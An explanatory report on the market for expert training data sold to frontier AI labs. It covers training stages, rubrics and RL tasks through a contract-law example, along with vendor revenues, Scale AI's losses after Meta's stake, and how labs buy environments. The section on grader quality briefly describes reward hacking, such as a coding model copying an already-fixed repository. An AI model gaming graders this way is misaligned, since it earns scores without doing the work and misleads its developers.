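# Expert data vendors and frontier AI training: is data quality or data volume the scarce input?

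## What do AI labs buy from data vendors, and what do "quality" and "volume" mean?

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), can gather most of the text they need from the web. But the web has few careful answers to a client's question about a particular indemnity clause, for example, and no lawyer's assessment of how a lab's own model answered one. Labs buy this kind of material from data vendors, which recruit contractors to write, grade and check it. Expert data is the part that comes from people with professional or academic expertise, such as lawyers, doctors and programmers.

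People disagree about how much expert data matters. Some think it determines how good a model is, while others think it is a commodity that any well-funded developer can buy or generate. The disagreement depends on what "quality" and "volume" mean, and their meanings change from one stage of training to the next.

### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers feed a model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. The Chinese developer DeepSeek pretrained the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. Most pretraining text is material such as web pages, code, and scientific papers, which people wrote for other purposes.

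Everything after pretraining is post-training, which turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this. Developers collect prompts with good answers, called demonstrations, and train the model to reproduce the answers. SFT uses far less data than pretraining. OpenAI used about 13,000 SFT prompts to make InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The developers of a recent small model collected more than ten million instruction–answer pairs and kept fewer than 100,000, according to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026).

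Training on preferences uses comparisons instead. A person reads two answers to one prompt and marks the better one, which makes a preference pair. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, developers can then train a second network, the reward model, to predict such choices, or use a method called direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves. A reward model gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y), and for each pair Ouyang and colleagues trained theirs to make this quantity small:

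−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the other one, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. InstructGPT used a reward model as the grader, so the 31,000 prompts in its RL stage needed no human labels. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, trace the current wave of RL to OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) counts 17,391 distinct problems in DAPO, a public collection of mathematics problems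 for RL.

Frontier labs do not publish what share of their training data goes to each stage, but the Allen Institute for AI did for its open model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of midtraining, an intermediate stage on more selective text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the total. Post-training still took about nine of the 56 days that the larger model needed, partly because the team ran each stage several times to find good settings.

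### From cheap labels to specialists

Early data vendors sold simple judgements in bulk, such as where a pedestrian is in a photograph or whether a comment is angry. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture-capital firm, estimates that such work pays about $5 an hour in poorer countries. In 2022 the vendor Surge AI re-examined GoEmotions, Google's collection of Reddit posts sorted by emotion, and judged 30% of the labels severely wrong. Workers in India had labelled "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love. Surge sells better labels, so it had a strong incentive to find fault, but this error is hard to dispute. Labelling the post correctly required familiarity with American sarcasm rather than a professor's expertise.

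For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. It tested whether candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers as the researchers did, and whether they could reply tactfully to delicate prompts. It did not select for professional qualifications, and the work did not call for them. Typical prompts asked for a story about a bear or for ways to regain enthusiasm for a career, and the contractors' demonstrations averaged 38 tokens, a sentence or two. Labellers still preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Because these labellers were ordinary readers, the result reflects what ordinary readers like.

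This arrangement works as long as the grader can tell which answer is better. Once a model writes fluent legal analysis, a lay grader can still judge its tone and layout, but not whether the rule it cites governs the contract. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a later Scale AI set of test questions in law and finance, used 182 professionals. The legal contributors all held a law degree, and those in finance needed a master's degree, a professional charter or six years' experience. Contrary Research found that by August 2026, Surge's recruiting subsidiary was advertising $75 to $150 an hour for legal, medical, financial and engineering specialists, compared with $25 to $50 for generalists.

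From 2024, labs wanted models that act as agents and carry out long jobs with software, and vendors began to sell RL environments. These are working copies of a website, a spreadsheet program or a code repository in which a model can attempt tasks.

### Five products, in contract law

Suppose a chain of clinics wants to buy scheduling software. The supplier's draft contract lets the chain leave early only if it pays half of all remaining fees, and the chain's lawyer asks a model what to send back.

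To produce a demonstration, a contracts lawyer writes the reply the model should have given. The lawyer explains that, as drafted, the fee is due even if the clinics leave because the software does not work. The lawyer then advises the clinics to ask for an exemption if the supplier is in breach and a cap of, say, three months' fees otherwise, and supplies wording for both.

For a preference pair, the lawyer reads two replies from the model. One proposes the exemption and the cap. The other advises the clinics to sign, claiming that courts never enforce penalties. The lawyer marks the first as better, though a lay grader might well have chosen the second, which is short and confident. This takes minutes, while the demonstration took perhaps an hour, but it teaches the model correspondingly less because the label records only which reply was better.

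A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an open-ended answer. The PRBench experts gave each criterion a whole-number weight between −10 and 10, with negative weights for faults. In that style, a short rubric for the clinics' question might run:

- +9: The response states that the fee applies even if the customer leaves because of the supplier's breach.
- +6: The response proposes a cap or a fee that declines over time.
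- +3: The response supplies replacement wording.
- −8: The response states that the customer can safely ignore the fee.

The score is the sum of the weights of all criteria that the answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. An answer that meets the first and third criteria scores 12/18, or 0.67. If it also tells the clinics to ignore the fee, its score drops to 4/18, or 0.22. Real rubrics are longer (a median of 17 criteria for PRBench's legal questions), and a language model usually checks the answer against them. Akyürek and colleagues required each criterion to test only one thing, to have a yes-or-no answer, and to contain whatever the grader needs to know, so the grader does not have to be a lawyer.

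An RL task consists of an instruction and a grader, and in contract work the model also needs a set of documents. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026), in *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting*, give an example from Harvey, a company that builds AI agents for legal work. The agent's client has exchanged several drafts of a services agreement with another company, whose latest draft adds a 50% early-termination fee, uncapped indemnities and a move to Delaware law, among other changes. The agent receives that draft, the earlier ones, emails that record past concessions, and a playbook of the positions its client allows. It has to accept what the parties have settled, keep negotiating where it has authority, reject what is plainly unacceptable and refer the rest to a human. It must then produce a marked-up contract and a list of open issues. The work is graded against an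 expert rubric, and missing a single criterion fails the task.

Harvey built this task for testing, but Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) point out in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* that the same criteria can also supply rewards in training. There is some evidence that legal rubrics work for this. In *Autodata* (2026), AI agents rather than lawyers wrote rubrics for legal training questions, and RL on those questions, graded with the rubrics, raised a small model's normalised score on PRBench's legal questions from 0.329 to 0.482. A model about a hundred times its size scored 0.446.

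The fifth product is the test question, which can look just like the other items, but the lab keeps it out of training. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), which describes a model for Japanese law, includes a test set built from official model contracts. Each item presents a scenario and one clause from the other side, and asks for the risks, the points to negotiate and a revised clause. The grader checks the answer for three to six points from the official commentary. The developers split the material by document to keep clauses from test contracts out of the training half. Every open model and training recipe they tried found between 17% and 27% of the points, compared with 47.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. (Opus 5.5 also did the grading, which may inflate its score.) They concluded that closing the gap probably requires more demonstrations, in the form of clause reviews from experts or a stronger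 model.

### The parts of quality

Correctness is the plainest part of quality, and the usual measure is whether a second person agrees. Independent experts agreed with 93.9% of PRBench's criteria, while InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another's choices 72.6% of the time. Approving a criterion someone else has written is easier than arriving at the same choice independently, so the gap does not show that lawyers are that much more consistent. Checking also reduces volume. *AgentTune* (2026) generated 5,361 questions about commercial contracts by machine and kept 3,992 after verification. Whether an item counts as correct also depends on the check. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that rule-based checkers can reject answers equivalent to the right one, and that superficial cues can sway AI graders.

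An item's difficulty depends on the model attempting it. It is usually measured by the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that succeed. As Li and colleagues observe, the same problem may be out of reach for one model, instructive for another and trivial for a third. A model learns almost nothing in RL from a task it always passes or always fails, so an item can lose its value even if its text doesn't change. Difficulty also depends on whether partial credit counts. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), which covers 120 of Harvey's legal tasks, the best model in July 2026, Claude Fable 5, met 93.6% of the individual criteria but passed only 14.2% of the tasks in full.

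Coverage and diversity are properties of the whole collection. Ten thousand reviews of non-disclosure agreements make a large but narrow dataset. Li and colleagues call coverage "a recipe, not a count", because it depends on the mix of sources, the filters and any models that generated the data. In the InstructGPT work, Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0. Both versions did slightly worse than the one trained on 13,000 demonstrations, which they attributed largely to coverage. The public collections leaned towards classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Some of the smaller set's prompts came through the same OpenAI service as the test prompts, though from different customers. This favours the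 smaller set in the comparison, but it also illustrates that coverage has to match some intended use.

The last part is a sound grader, one that gives high scores only to work that has done the job. Barber and Denain had input from 18 people at labs and environment companies, who consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. Reward hacking is earning a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. For example, a coding model might look up a later version of the repository in which someone has already fixed the bug. In contract review, a memo that lists every conceivable risk could meet most of the criteria in a carelessly written rubric.

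To test AI graders, Akyürek and colleagues had AI models and pairs of experts apply the rubrics to the same answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The AI grader they chose reached 0.60 with the experts, and the experts reached 0.59 with each other. The grader therefore agreed with the experts about as well as a second lawyer or financier would have, though neither figure is high. The answers also came from ordinary use of finished models. RL is a harder test, because a model in training gets thousands of chances to find whatever the grader overlooks.

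### What to count as volume

Tokens are the natural unit of data in pretraining because the model predicts each one separately and is corrected on each prediction. Any readable text can be used, and no one has to label it.

After pretraining, a lab is paying for human decisions, and token counts no longer measure how many it has bought. Another of Harvey's tasks is to write a memo on which of a company's contracts would cause trouble in a takeover. Its rubric has 57 criteria, which fill only a few pages but require a great deal of a lawyer's attention. A model produces far more text than that when it attempts such tasks. Artificial Analysis counted about 117,000 output tokens per task for Claude Fable 5. At 64 attempts, a plausible number in RL training, one task would yield about 7.5 million tokens, none of which the lab bought. It therefore makes more sense to measure volume in tasks, prompts,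 demonstrations and labelled pairs.

Even these counts are misleading unless the items are distinct. The original DAPO file repeats each problem 100 times, so its 1.7 million rows contain about 17,000 problems. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt. Each ranking produces six to 36 pairs, so 33,000 prompts yield at least about 200,000 pairs. When the researchers shuffled those pairs together as independent examples, the reward model overfitted (it memorised its training data) after a single pass, so they had to treat all the pairs from one prompt as one item.

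### Scarce inputs and differentiators

The scarce input, whether quality or volume, is the one that would improve the model most if a lab spent another dollar on it. This is the input with the largest value of (∂P/∂x)/p, where P is the model's performance, x is the amount of the input and p is its price. Which input is scarce can differ between training stages and between labs, and it changes as a lab spends. An input can be expensive and laborious to produce without being scarce in this sense.

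After the first release, the Olmo 3 team continued RL on the same tasks, from 750 training steps to 2,300. The score on IFBench, a test of instruction-following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and the score on the 2025 AIME mathematics contest rose from 72.5 to 78.1, though a chat benchmark fell by five points. Performance was still improving when the team ran out of computing power and stopped. More computing therefore improved the model without new data. Nobody tested whether spending the same money on new tasks would have improved it more.

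A differentiator is an input that one lab has and its rivals cannot readily obtain. Two labs whose models both fail at negotiating services agreements might buy the same thousand tasks from a vendor. If nothing else on the market would have improved either model as much, the tasks were the scarce input for both labs, but they gave neither lab an advantage over the other. Another lab might have exclusive access to a law firm's annotated non-disclosure agreements when its model already reviews such agreements without error. That archive is a differentiator because rivals cannot get it, even though training on it would not improve the lab's model.

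Barber and Denain report that vendors sell environments and tasks either exclusively to one lab or to several at once. Contrary Research reports that most of Surge's customers also buy from Surge's competitors. A lab that spends heavily on expert data may therefore be doing so to keep up with other labs.

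## Who sells expert data, and how large is the market?

Most companies that sell expert data to labs started in other businesses. Some ran crowds of low-paid annotators, others found jobs for programmers or students, and one sold software meant to reduce the need for human labellers. They changed their business as the labs' orders changed, some within a year.

### Where the vendors came from

Scale AI and Appen began as labelling companies, with large workforces doing simple tasks. Scale, which Alexandr Wang founded in 2016, later added a platform called Outlier for work on language models. Edwin Chen started Surge AI, also a labelling company, in 2020 because he had struggled to get good labels in his jobs at Twitter, Google and Facebook. He funded it with his savings and has never taken outside capital. Contrary Research reports that Surge charges 1.5 to 10 times as much as its competitors.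 It pitches to the researchers who will use the data, hoping they can see the difference in quality. A two-hour call with a researcher at Google led to a contract that grew to more than $100 million a year.

Mercor, micro1 and Handshake were recruiters before they sold expert data. Mercor's three founders were students in 2023 when they began placing engineers from India with American start-ups. Their first client paid $500 a week, of which they kept about 30%. They could not screen enough people by hand, so they soon built an AI system that interviews candidates by video for 20 minutes.

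*揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026) draws on an interview that one of Mercor's investors held with the founders. In the founders' account, Mercor recruited more than a thousand engineers for frontier labs through Scale, which is now a competitor. After some of the engineers complained about payment and their treatment by the platform, Mercor went to the labs directly. Micro1 started in 2022 and, like Mercor, began with an AI interviewer. Handshake has run a job site for college students since 2014, has 18 million students and alumni in its network, and began selling to labs in 2025.

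Turing placed software engineers with companies until 2022, when OpenAI asked it to help train Codex, a model that writes code. Stanford researchers founded Snorkel AI in 2019 to sell software that labels data by statistical methods, so that customers would need less human labour. According to *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026), the company switched in 2025 to selling finished datasets made with tens of thousands of human experts.

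Some newer companies, such as Prime Intellect and Mechanize, have built RL environments from the start and never did labelling. The older vendors are now entering this business. Surge had set up a unit for environments by September 2025, and Mercor bought two specialists in 2026, Sepal AI in February and Deeptune in July. Deeptune's staff had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in, according to Mercor's chief executive in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). He had also personally invested in Deeptune before Mercor bought it, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). The vendors are attracted by the potential revenue, since Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in a single year, close to Surge's total revenue in 2024.

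### Gross and net revenue

Vendors usually quote gross revenue, the total they bill customers, rather than net revenue, which is what remains after they pay contractors. When Mercor's revenue first drew attention in 2025, its chief executive defended quoting the gross figure as a common practice that audit firms recommend. He said Surge and Scale do the same, according to TechCrunch's *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate*.

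Mercor is the best documented case, because journalists obtained its financial documents. In July 2026, The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported that its gross revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, 70% more than in the whole of 2025. Companies that develop foundation models paid about 91% of this, and all other customers paid the remaining $55 million or so. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

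According to a Chinese-language summary of the same article (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*), Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after such direct costs, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

These margins fit what is known of Mercor's prices. If a vendor adds a markup k to what it pays its contractors, and has no other direct costs, its gross margin is

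k / (1 + k)

Contrary Research cites a reported markup of about 35% in early 2024, which is equivalent to a margin of about 26% (0.35/1.35). A margin of 33% corresponds to a markup of about 49%. For every $100 it paid experts, Mercor therefore billed about $137 in 2025 and about $149 in the spring of 2026. It may have raised its prices or sold more products that do not depend on hourly work. For instance, if Mercor sells the same environment or dataset to two labs, it pays the people who made it only once.

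The $2 billion revenue figure in most accounts of Mercor is an annual rate, calculated by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*, traces it to a July post by Foody, who wrote that annualised revenue had passed $2 billion in June. June revenue was therefore about $167 million. Revenue for January to May comes to $447 million, or about $89 million a month. Mercor also disclosed in May that it was paying contractors more than $14 million a week. If that was two thirds of revenue, it was billing about $91 million a month, close to the January to May average. June revenue was therefore nearly twice that of a typical month earlier in the year. Mercor told investors that it expected the annual rate to reach $2.8 billion by December, but a single month of such growth is weak evidence for an annual figure.

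Gross margin also leaves out many of a company's expenses. After all its expenses, including its own staff, Mercor made a profit of $6 million in the first half of 2025. Foody says the company now spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employees' salaries.

In November 2026 Mercor announced it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its October 2025 valuation. The $750 million includes a tender offer, in which employees sell shares they already hold, and Riley notes that the company has not said how much is new capital. The valuation is ten times the June rate of gross revenue and about 30 times what Mercor would keep from that revenue after paying its contractors.

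Investors are paying for growth well beyond sales to the labs. 周 reports that Mercor forecasts nearly $69 billion in revenue for 2030, with a gross margin of 56%. Large companies outside AI would supply 57% of the revenue and model developers less than a third. But a third of $69 billion is $23 billion, about 20 times the annual rate at which model developers were buying in the first half of 2026. Even if Mercor depended much less on labs, it would need them to spend far more than they do now to meet the forecast, unless their share fell to a few per cent.

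Estimates of Handshake's size depend heavily on whether they use gross or net revenue. The Information separately reported that its AI business was grossing nearly $1 billion a year, up from $550 million in January and between $5 million and $10 million a year earlier. Handshake's accounts are not available, but if it pays contractors the same share of revenue as Mercor does, its net revenue would be about $330 million a year. A software company with $1 billion in sales has no comparable payment to make, so it would be a much larger business.

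The table gives the latest figures for eight vendors. "Annual rate" means recent revenue scaled up to a year.

| Vendor | Latest revenue | Gross or net | Latest valuation | Origin of the revenue figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion annual rate, June 2026 | Gross | $20 billion, November 2026 | Company statement, in Riley |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion, full year 2024 | Gross, according to Mercor's chief executive | No investment round; *Forbes* estimate of $24 billion, September 2025 | Company figure, in Contrary Research |
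| Handshake (AI business) | Nearly $1 billion annual rate, 2026 | Gross | $3.5 billion for the whole company, January 2022 | Press report by The Information |
| Scale AI | $870 million, full year 2024 | Gross, according to Mercor's chief executive | $29 billion, June 2025 | Press reports, in Contrary Research |
| micro1 | $500 million annual rate, August 2026 | Gross | $500 million, September 2025 | Origin not stated, in Contrary Research |
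| Snorkel AI | $375 million annual rate, September 2026 | Not stated | $3.5 billion, September 2026 | Company statement, in Deutscher |
| Turing | About $300 million annual rate, undated | Not stated | $2.2 billion, March 2025 | Company statement, in Contrary Research |
| Prime Intellect | Over $100 million annual rate, July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated; raised $130 million, July 2026 | Company statement, in Contrary Research |

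Several of the valuations are out of date. Handshake's was set three years before it started its AI business, and micro1's was set when its revenue was less than a fifth of the August 2026 rate.

### Scale AI and Meta

Until June 2025 Scale was the best-known company in the trade. It had revenue of $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to CryptoRank. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company and hired Wang to lead its own AI effort. *Meta Befriends Scale AI* reports that Meta's shares carried no votes and that Scale planned to distribute some of the money to its existing shareholders. Jason Droege, Scale's strategy chief, became interim chief executive.

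Other labs had reason to worry about Meta's stake in Scale even though it carried no voting rights. A lab that orders a thousand tasks on spreadsheet errors reveals to its vendor that its model is bad at spreadsheets. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* lists unreleased model outputs, rubrics and roadmaps among what customers hand over. It also reports that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, a tenth of Scale's expected revenue, before pulling back. Contrary Research names OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI among the other customers that ended their contracts.

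OpenAI gave a different account of its departure. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of its data, and that it had begun to wind down the work before Meta's investment. OpenAI had been looking for providers of more specialised data for its more advanced models. It may have played down how much it relied on Scale, but Scale's explanation for its layoffs partly supports this account. In July 2025, Scale laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors. OODA Loop, citing Bloomberg, reports that Droege's memo blamed excessive layers of management but also mentioned "shifts in market demand". The Meta deal seems to have sped up a shift from general labelling to specialist work that had already begun.

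Mercor gained most visibly. Its annual rate rose from $100 million in March 2025 to over $450 million in September, and SiliconANGLE (2025) suggests that Scale's former customers contributed to this. Mercor co-founder Adarsh Hiremath said that a start-up's "biggest competitor gets torpedoed overnight" only rarely. But Mercor was already growing by 50% a month in September 2024, well before Meta's deal with Scale, so it is unclear how much of the increase resulted from the deal. Surge entered talks in July 2025 to raise up to $1 billion, partly to take advantage of customers leaving Scale, but had announced no completed round by August 2026. Uber stopped using Scale and began labelling its own data. CryptoRank counts it among the companies that entered the market to sell labelling to others.

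Scale sued Mercor that September, alleging that a former employee had taken more than 100 confidential documents about Scale's customer strategies to his new job at Mercor. The same month, Droege described Scale's future in an interview as AI applications and services, with a focus on government (Axios, *Scale AI's Jason Droege*, 2025).

The company has since followed that plan. In July 2026 it appointed Francis deSouza, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive. It expects its applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months, according to Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026). Scale AI's announcement (2026) lists BP and the Mayo Clinic as new customers and still describes frontier data as one of its two core businesses. It also quotes Wang as chairman of Scale's board, so he kept that post while working for Meta,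 which is awkward for labs that compete with Meta.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* that Scale cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team in early December 2026. A spokesperson said the company was still investing in the business and restructuring to serve labs better. Scale's full-time staff had fallen to roughly 1,300 by the middle of the year, and it was aiming for more than $1 billion in revenue in 2026. That would exceed its 2024 revenue but is only about half of what it had once expected for 2025. Faisal still lists OpenAI and Google among the labs the team serves, so they may have kept some work with Scale or come back.

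Meta did not come to rely on the vendor it half owned, and also bought data from Mercor until Mercor had a security breach in March 2026. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June Meta had drafted some of its own engineers to label data, and that the 6,500-person unit they joined was in open revolt.

### Few buyers, many sellers

Scale's losses were sudden because few companies buy frontier data. The market is an oligopsony, with few buyers and many sellers, so each seller depends on a buyer more than the buyer depends on it. A lab that leaves one vendor also usually has another already working for it.

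A vendor with Mercor's 2026 margin that billed a lab $100 million a year would pay contractors $67 million and keep $33 million. If the lab demanded a 10% discount and contractor pay stayed the same, the vendor would keep $23 million, about 30% less. If the vendor refused and the lab left, it would lose the whole $33 million. The vendor is therefore better off accepting almost any discount of less than a third, unless it can quickly find another customer for the same experts. A lab that leaves has to wait while another vendor finds and briefs people, but the wait is shorter if that vendor has already done similar work.

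The market's history suggests that labs do leave vendors. OpenAI had bought from Surge since 2021 but dropped it in 2025, while keeping Mercor and Invisible Technologies. Cohere, one of Surge's earliest customers, moved the work in-house in 2023 despite seeing what it called "big lifts" in performance from Surge's data. Meta suspended its projects with Mercor after Mercor's breach and had not resumed them by late July. Most of a vendor's costs are payments to contractors, which stop when a project does, so the vendor can survive losing a lab's business and the contractors bear much of the risk.

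Some evidence also suggests that vendors have bargaining power. Surge charges a large premium, which it could not do if every lab saw its data as interchangeable with cheaper data, and Mercor's margin rose while it depended on a few powerful customers. 周 goes further and argues that companies like Mercor are beginning to gain control over OpenAI and Anthropic, because models are now so similar that exclusive, effective data almost decides each round of competition. Labs' departures from Surge and Scale are hard to reconcile with this, since a lab under a supplier's control could not have left so easily, though it might find it harder to replace several vendors at once.

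Labs also gain bargaining power because new vendors appear quickly. Handshake went from less than $10 million to nearly $1 billion a year in about twelve months. Micro1 had an annual rate of $7 million at the start of 2025, $100 million that December and $500 million in August 2026. It had raised only $41.6 million from investors in total. Snorkel's chief executive says the company has grown more than 18-fold since launching its data service nearly a year earlier, which implies it started from about $20 million.

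Contrary Research takes micro1 as the clearest evidence that others can copy the expert marketplace without much capital. Jai Das told Riley that Mercor has built "something hard to replicate" over several years of work with the labs, though his firm, Sapphire Ventures, has invested in Mercor and benefits if this is true. The fast entrants also built on what they already had. Handshake had its students, micro1 its interviewing system and Snorkel its methods for checking labels, so the part they could copy quickly was selling these things to labs.

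So far the newcomers and the leader, Mercor, have grown at the same time, with labs buying more from nearly every vendor. If lab budgets stagnated or fell, vendors could grow only by taking orders from one another, and labs would be more likely to demand the discount in the example above.

This explains why vendors are looking for other customers. Scale has its applications business, and Mercor wants to help ordinary companies test and train models on their own work. Mercor's fundraising material lists Citi, Blue Owl and the payments company Ramp as customers, and it expects start-ups and large companies together to bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028. Such customers brought in $55 million in the first half of 2026, which is a small base for that plan. Nvidia, which took part in the November round, is also an important customer, according to 周. Rival labs may not mind if Nvidia's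 stake is small, but Scale's experience shows why they might ask about it.

### Estimates of the whole market

Published estimates of the market differ by a factor of more than ten. Contrary Research cites one that puts data labelling at $2.6 billion in 2026, rising to about $7 billion by 2031. Another, which also includes data collection, rises from $3.8 billion in 2024 to $17.1 billion by 2030. Contrary Research's own estimate, based on AI spending, is $35 billion to $70 billion.

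The lowest estimate is almost certainly less than labs now spend. The revenues in the table total about $6.3 billion, although this sum mixes calendar years with annual rates and may count some money twice, for example when one vendor recruits for another. Mercor and Handshake alone account for about $3 billion. Market reports of this kind probably miss large private contracts between labs and vendors, such as the $150 million that Meta spent with Surge in 2024.

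The highest estimate has a different problem. It starts from the roughly $700 billion that five large technology companies are investing in 2026, mostly in data centres and equipment. It multiplies this by 50%, because computing makes up over half of AI companies' expenses, and then by the 10% to 20% of computing costs that AI companies are said to spend on data:

$700 billion × 0.5 × (0.1 to 0.2) = $35 billion to $70 billion

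But the five companies also build data centres for their other businesses and for customers who don't train models, so a percentage based on AI companies' budgets can't be applied to theirs. The 10% to 20% figure comes from the chief executive of Turing, which sells data. An annual total in the high single-digit billions of dollars, before contractors are paid, fits the vendors' own figures much better. That total includes sales to Chinese labs, which spend about $500 million a year with American vendors.

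Even an exact total would be a poor measure of the market for expert data, because vendors' revenue combines the work of lawyers and doctors with that of generalists, and training material with test questions. Surge has published no revenue figure since 2024, although it may still be one of the two largest vendors. Of the vendors in the table, only Mercor has a documented gross margin, and its documents, as reported, do not divide the 91% among individual labs. A lab's own spending is even harder to see from outside. When Cohere moves annotation in-house or Meta assigns engineers to labelling, the cost goes into salaries and does not appear in any vendor's revenue.

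## How does a lab buy expert data, from specification to acceptance?

Labs publish little about how they buy expert data. The fullest public account is Barber and Denain's interview study from early 2026. They spoke with nine people and got written answers from nine more, all anonymous, who worked for companies that build RL environments, frontier labs or "neolabs" (newer, smaller AI developers). Those who sell environments benefit if buyers expect high prices, but a neolab researcher confirmed what the sellers said about the price of a task.

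Suppose a lab wants 400 RL tasks on contract negotiation, at $1,000 each, within three months. The order's size and price fall within the ranges the interviewees gave.

### From a weakness to a specification

A lab's order begins with something the lab cares about and its model does badly. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs concentrate on work that is valuable and quantifiable. Demand for coding is still high, while demand for mathematics may be shrinking, partly because it transfers less well to other skills. The founder expected the fastest growth in office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

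In this case, the lab's model meets most of the criteria in negotiation tasks but passes few tasks in full, as Claude Fable 5 did on Harvey's legal tasks. The lab needs to know why before it buys any data. The model may lack legal knowledge, lose track of which draft contained a concession, or be unable to open some of the files. If staff look only at the scores, they may buy contract law data when the problem is file formats. They can check by giving the model the relevant clauses and emails on one page. If it then negotiates well, it has enough legal knowledge and needs training in finding information across documents.

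The lab then writes a specification that describes what the agent receives, what it must deliver, how the grader scores the result and how hard the tasks should be. Some labs keep their own environments and ask vendors for material that fits them, according to seanzcai's *An AI Bubble is a human data problem*. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) believe that Anthropic requires vendors to use particular sandbox frameworks in most domains. A sandbox is an isolated setting in which an agent can run software. A common framework saves the lab from adapting each vendor's product separately.

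Interviewees also wanted tasks of varying difficulty. One suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the hardest become learnable as the model improves. A lab might drop a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. Interviewees also wanted the tasks to share skills, so that practice on one helps with others. In the contract order, many tasks might require the agent to find past concessions in an email chain, but each would involve a different deal.

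Ambiguous instructions can spoil an order at this point. Suppose the specification says that the agent must refer "significant changes" to a human. One lawyer counts a move to Delaware law as significant, and another does not. A model that accepts the move fails the first lawyer's tasks and passes the second's for the same action. Reviewers will see experts repeatedly disagree over one criterion while each expert remains consistent, whereas careless work would produce errors scattered across many criteria. A clearer instruction fixes the ambiguity, but careless contractors need supervision or replacement. If nobody looks for disagreement, the lab may mistake the ambiguous tasks for hard ones because their pass rates are low.

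### Choosing vendors and people

The lab might next ask three vendors for 30 tasks each. Such a pilot reveals gross failures but is too small to rank vendors reliably. If one vendor makes faulty tasks 10% of the time and another 20%, the worse vendor will deliver as many faulty tasks as the better one or fewer in about 18% of pilots this size. A vendor can also put its best experts on the pilot and less skilled ones on the main order. The lab can detect this by applying the pilot's checks to random samples from later batches.

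A pilot also barely tests a vendor's capacity. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and between one and three main customers. A team that small may produce 30 excellent tasks and then struggle with 400. One founder told Barber and Denain that the main advantage of large vendors such as Mercor and Surge is that "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a project faster than a lab could hire.

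The big labs buy environments in different ways. Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies. Anthropic is often a new company's first customer and sometimes advises it on how to build environments. They suggest that Anthropic wants many competing suppliers so that prices fall, though it then has more suppliers to manage. In their account, OpenAI buys from fewer companies but spends more in total. At Google DeepMind, researchers in separate teams choose their own environments.

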